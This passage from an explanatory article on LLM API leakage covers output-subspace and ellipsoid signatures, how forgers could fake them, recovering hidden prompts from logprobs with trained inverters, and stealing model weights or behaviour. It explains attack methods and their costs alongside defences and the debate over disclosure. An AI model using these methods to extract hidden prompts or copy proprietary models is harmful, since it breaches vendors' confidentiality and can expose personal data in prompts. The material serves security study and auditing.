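The low-rank case refers to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If a vendor applies it to the last layer, that layer's weight matrix W becomes W + AB, where A has only r columns and B only r rows. Any hidden vector x with Bx = 0 gives the same logits before and after the update, and these vectors form a space of at least d − r dimensions. The old and new logit subspaces therefore share at least d − r dimensions and together span at most d + r. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 4,112 dimensions, whereas a full fine-tune could give up to 8,192.

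Finlayson and colleagues proposed looking for a factorisation of the outputs that has this form, but they left finding an efficient algorithm to future work. Counting the dimensions of the combined outputs would be simpler but could mislead, because a full fine-tune may change W so little in most directions that rounding error hides the change.

The second row of the table is ambiguous too. LoRA on the inner layers does not change W, so from outside it looks the same as a new hidden prompt. An API that runs several slightly different copies of a model would also return different logits when the vendor had changed nothing, so the customer would first have to learn how much the logits normally vary. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same comparison to learn whether a vendor's fine-tuning service changes the last layer.

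The subspace also reveals tokens that a model can never rank first. In the toy model from earlier, A's logit is always the average of C's and D's, so A can tie with them but never beat both. This happens whenever a token's row in W is a weighted average of other rows, and so lies within their convex hull. Multiplying by the unknown matrix G preserves averages, so WG is enough to find these tokens. A customer could use them to provoke odd behaviour, for example by asking the model to repeat one.

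### Faking a signature

Anyone who has extracted a model's output subspace can also forge outputs that fit it, since every linear combination of the basis vectors lies in that subspace. A company could use this to make its own model's outputs look like a competitor's.

The ellipsoid is much harder to fake. In the toy version with hidden vectors of length 1, the logits x for A and y for C satisfy 2x² − 2xy + y² = 1. Suppose a forger knows the subspace but not this equation, and picks 0.6 for A and 1.3 for C. The linear relations then give 0.7 for B and −0.1 for D, so the result passes the linear test. But the left side of the equation comes to 0.85 instead of 1, which puts the point inside the ellipse. Picking 1.4 for C would have put it on the ellipse.

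A verifier who knows the ellipsoid can check an output with little computation by mapping it back to the sphere and confirming that its length is 1. A forger has to find a new point on the ellipsoid without knowing its equation. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to do this without fitting the ellipsoid, which is impractical for large models. They could not prove that no shortcut exists, so they call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable. Forgery would be far easier for a model as small as babbage-002.

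The group tested ellipsoids on four large open models: OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. These models have different vocabularies, so the group found the tokens that all four share. They then moved each model's outputs into every other model's subspace, keeping the probabilities of the shared tokens as close as possible to the originals. This amounts to forging the linear signature, so the models could be told apart only by their ellipsoids. The group could still identify the true source from the ellipsoids, and could even distinguish the final OLMo 2 from the last copy saved before it. But the test relied on published weights, so an outsider could not have run it on a model whose weights are secret.

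Ordinary settings do little damage to the signature. A constant temperature rescales the ellipsoid, so all the outputs miss the original ellipsoid by the same amount, which a verifier can recognise. If the API returns values for fewer than d tokens, a genuine output falls inside the ellipsoid's projection onto those tokens. An output outside the projection must come from another model, but an output inside it could also come from another model.

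The signature is easy to remove, however, because any change to the outputs or the last layer destroys or alters it. It is also absent from plain text, such as a paragraph copied from a chat, where a watermark that a vendor builds into the model's word choices can show up. Checking an ellipsoid takes logprobs for about d tokens, though only at one position in the text.

### The ellipsoid as a secret key

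Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipsoid for message authentication, because logprobs are easy to check against it but hard to forge. In standard message authentication, the sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to compute a short tag from each message, and the receiver recomputes the tag to confirm that the message is genuine. In their proposal, the ellipsoid is the key, the logprobs are the message, and the logprobs' exact position on the ellipsoid is the tag.

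One hypothetical law would require vendors to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the vendor denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's logprobs against the vendor's ellipsoid. The vendor would not have to reveal its prompts or the rest of the model.

A dishonest user could save genuine outputs from many conversations and splice them into an answer that the model never gave. The spliced answer would pass because the check covers one token at a time. Finlayson and colleagues suggest keeping a database of everything the vendor has produced, which might cost too much. Alternatively, the verifier could use the prompt-recovery methods described below to test whether each list of logprobs fits the text that supposedly came before it.

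The third party would need to be very trustworthy, since anyone who can verify outputs with a shared key can also forge them. Security is also weak by cryptographic standards, because the difficulty of forging grows only polynomially with the model's width. The proposal also requires a vendor to supply logprobs, which most vendors now withhold. In 2025, the group wrote that OpenAI was the only major vendor still offering them, for a few models and only through workarounds.

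### Recovering hidden prompts

Many services give the model instructions that users can't see, and full output distributions can help recover them. Morris and colleagues showed this in 2023, before either group had published its attack on the last layer. In one experiment, they replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The change still affected the model's next-token probabilities many words later, mostly for tokens it was very unlikely to choose.

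A small language model, T5, was trained on more than two million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from Llama 2 7B's 32,000 logprobs for the next token, which were cut into 42 pieces. It recovered 26.6% of unseen prompts word for word, and 23.4% for the chat version of Llama 2. Neither a similar model that saw only the target's text nor GPT-4, when shown the most likely tokens, recovered any prompts word for word from the chat version. Many of T5's failures were close. For example, it reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

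The method worked poorly unless it had almost the entire distribution, so a short list of top logprobs would not have been enough. Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone at a temperature of zero. A vendor would also have to remove logit bias, because the researchers' own binary search uses it to rebuild the distribution from such text.

Nazir and colleagues gave the inverter logprobs from many successive tokens of the answer instead of one. This was practical because about d logprobs carry the same information as the full list. Later tokens help because a model often returns to parts of the prompt as it writes. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable only when the model wrote "fear".

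Their method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), also uses T5. The table gives the share of prompts each method recovered exactly. The code and conversation prompts come from collections not used to train PILS.

| Target | Prompts | Best rival method | Rival | PILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | General instructions | Morris and colleagues | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Code | Inversion from text | 16.9% | 60.5% |
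| Llama 2 Chat | Conversations | Morris and colleagues | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 | General instructions | Inversion from text | 41.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 | Code | Asking for the prompt | 61.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama 2 | Conversations | Asking for the prompt | 64.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | General instructions | Not tested | – | 32.6% |

Simply asking the model for its prompt works well on the base version of Llama 2 because models without chat training tend to repeat their context. The figures make this method look somewhat better than it is, since the researchers chose the best-performing request after seeing the results. None of the requests recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version.

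PILS recovered more prompts when given more of the answer than it was trained on. A version trained on 16 tokens recovered 23.4% of the code prompts from Llama 2 Chat when given 16 tokens and 56.7% when given 32.

System prompts, the standing instructions that companies most want to hide, were much harder to recover than general instructions. On BLEU, which scores overlapping wording from 0 to 100, PILS reached 7.7 and 10.8 on two collections of system prompts and 79.4 on general instructions. It still beat inversion from text on the same model. PILS also worked poorly on models it was not trained on. For Mistral 7B, an inverter trained on Llama 2 Chat scored 37.7 on a measure of shared words, while a method that reads only text scored 61.0.

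Recovering a hidden prompt from a secret model would be expensive because the attacker would first have to train an inverter on that model. Recording 64 tokens of one answer from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo takes about 294,000 logprobs, which would have cost some 37 cents with the reference-token method. But Nazir and colleagues trained most versions of their inverter on two million answers of 16 tokens each. Collecting that many through the API would take 147 billion logprobs, which would have cost around $184,000 under the early 2024 rules, or about $2.7 million with the best search method that doesn't use logprobs. They avoided this cost by running open models themselves. The attacker would also need an interface that adds the hidden prompt but still accepts logit bias, and chat applications usually show users only text.

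### Copying more than the last layer

Recovering the last layer raises the question of whether an attacker could also copy the remaining layers. Some theorists have set aside the layers and studied which kinds of language model anyone could learn efficiently from queries.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) defines a language model's rank using a table with a column for every possible opening of a text and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of the continuation given the opening. A model has rank S if the table has rank at most S for openings of every length. Such models include hidden Markov models, early language models that move at random between S internal states and produce a token from each.

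Liu and Moitra proved that an attacker can copy any low-rank language model by choosing openings and reading random continuations, without seeing any probabilities. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the rank S, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the desired accuracy. The algorithm stores at most about S openings of each length and describes all others as combinations of them. Each added token changes the combination, and small errors could multiply at every step. The algorithm prevents this by repeatedly replacing the estimate with the closest valid one, using a measure of distance under which the correction does not amplify earlier errors.

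The proof does not cover ordinary transformers, because it requires the probabilities to have low rank. The softmax bottleneck limits the rank of the logits, but exponentiating the entries of a low-rank matrix generally produces a matrix that no longer has low rank.

Golowich and colleagues found that, in open models, a matrix of logits for many prompts and continuations is approximately low-rank. For OLMo-7B, the i-th singular value falls roughly in proportion to 1/i^0.54. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank can achieve a given accuracy however large the matrix is, whereas below 0.5 the required rank grows with the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1B had an exponent of 0.37.

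They also proved that an attacker with access to logits can efficiently copy any model whose logits have exactly low rank in this sense. Such a model is equivalent to a simple recurrent network, which keeps a short vector and multiplies it by a different matrix for each new token. Passively collected text would not be enough in general, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a problem that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently from random samples.

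Real models are only approximately low-rank. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the guarantee to approximate cases, but only if the error shrinks in proportion to 1/rank^C for some large constant C as the rank rises. They measured an exponent of about 0.1 in OLMo 2 1B, so halving the error would take a rank about 1,000 times higher.

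They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The copy had a rank of 4,000 and produced mostly readable sentences, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". This falls short of copying a commercial model. Even if the method could copy one, it would not reveal the layer below W, because it produces a different kind of model that behaves similarly.

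An attacker could instead train a copy around the recovered layer. The attacker would not need to know G, since the new lower layers could learn to produce G⁻¹h instead of h. The attacker could also convert each full output into d numbers and train the lower layers to match them. But W makes up only about 2% of a model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, so training the other 98% would be ordinary distillation with one layer already in place. Carlini and colleagues left such uses of the stolen weights to future work.

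### Vulnerability or feature

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a security vulnerability, so they warned vendors and waited before publishing. They saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the last layer, but they worried that anyone could take exact parameters from a deployed model at all, since later attacks might take more. They cite the independent discovery by Finlayson's group as a reason to publish, because malicious attackers could have found the same flaw.

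Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak a feature. In their 2024 paper, they argue that customers who can detect unannounced changes have more reason to trust a vendor, and that these benefits outweigh the harm. A competitor could not improve its own model by learning another model's width. Cheaper full outputs do help people imitate a model or recover prompts, but the group considers these existing threats that the leak only makes more efficient. They see no need for vendors to change their APIs.

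The evidence so far supports both groups' view that the harm from recovering the last layer is modest. None of the work on copying whole models depends on having that layer's weights, W, and the strongest theoretical results do not yet apply to large transformers.

Carlini and colleagues also asked whether the leak adds to the threat from distillation. It probably adds little. *SODA* (2026) describes training on a model's written answers as the standard way to distil proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose logits are unavailable. Full distributions contain more information per token, but even with the subspace shortcut, rebuilding them for a 500-token answer would take about 500,000 calls and cost $2.50 at early 2024 prices, compared with one call for the text alone.

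Prompt recovery is the best evidence of harm, and it weakens Finlayson and colleagues' case for leaving APIs alone. All three of them also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Nazir, which more than doubled the recovery rate for chat prompts by using the structure they had called a feature. That paper describes the result as an important security consideration for APIs and says removing logit bias would block the attack. However, the high recovery rates are for ordinary prompts to open models, and system prompts mostly stayed hidden.

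Some people would also count prompt recovery as a benefit. Morris and colleagues argue that secret prompts make language models harder to scrutinise and regulate, although they acknowledge that prompts can contain personal information.

The case for auditing has a similar weakness because the successful identification tests used open models whose identity the researchers already knew. Finlayson's group made only one measurement of a commercial model, the approximate width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and did not report detecting an unannounced change by a vendor. Customers could have run such checks in early 2024, but only while vendors left the API open. After the restrictions of March 2024, checking one output against a known subspace would take about 15,000 calls instead of 1,000. That is still affordable, but finding the subspace of a secret model is a larger obstacle.

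A vendor that wanted outside checks could give an auditor its model's last layer and full outputs. The auditor could then run the same tests of the model's identity and updates without the vendor letting every customer rebuild full distributions. But customers would have to rely on the vendor's cooperation, which Finlayson and colleagues' method was meant to make unnecessary.
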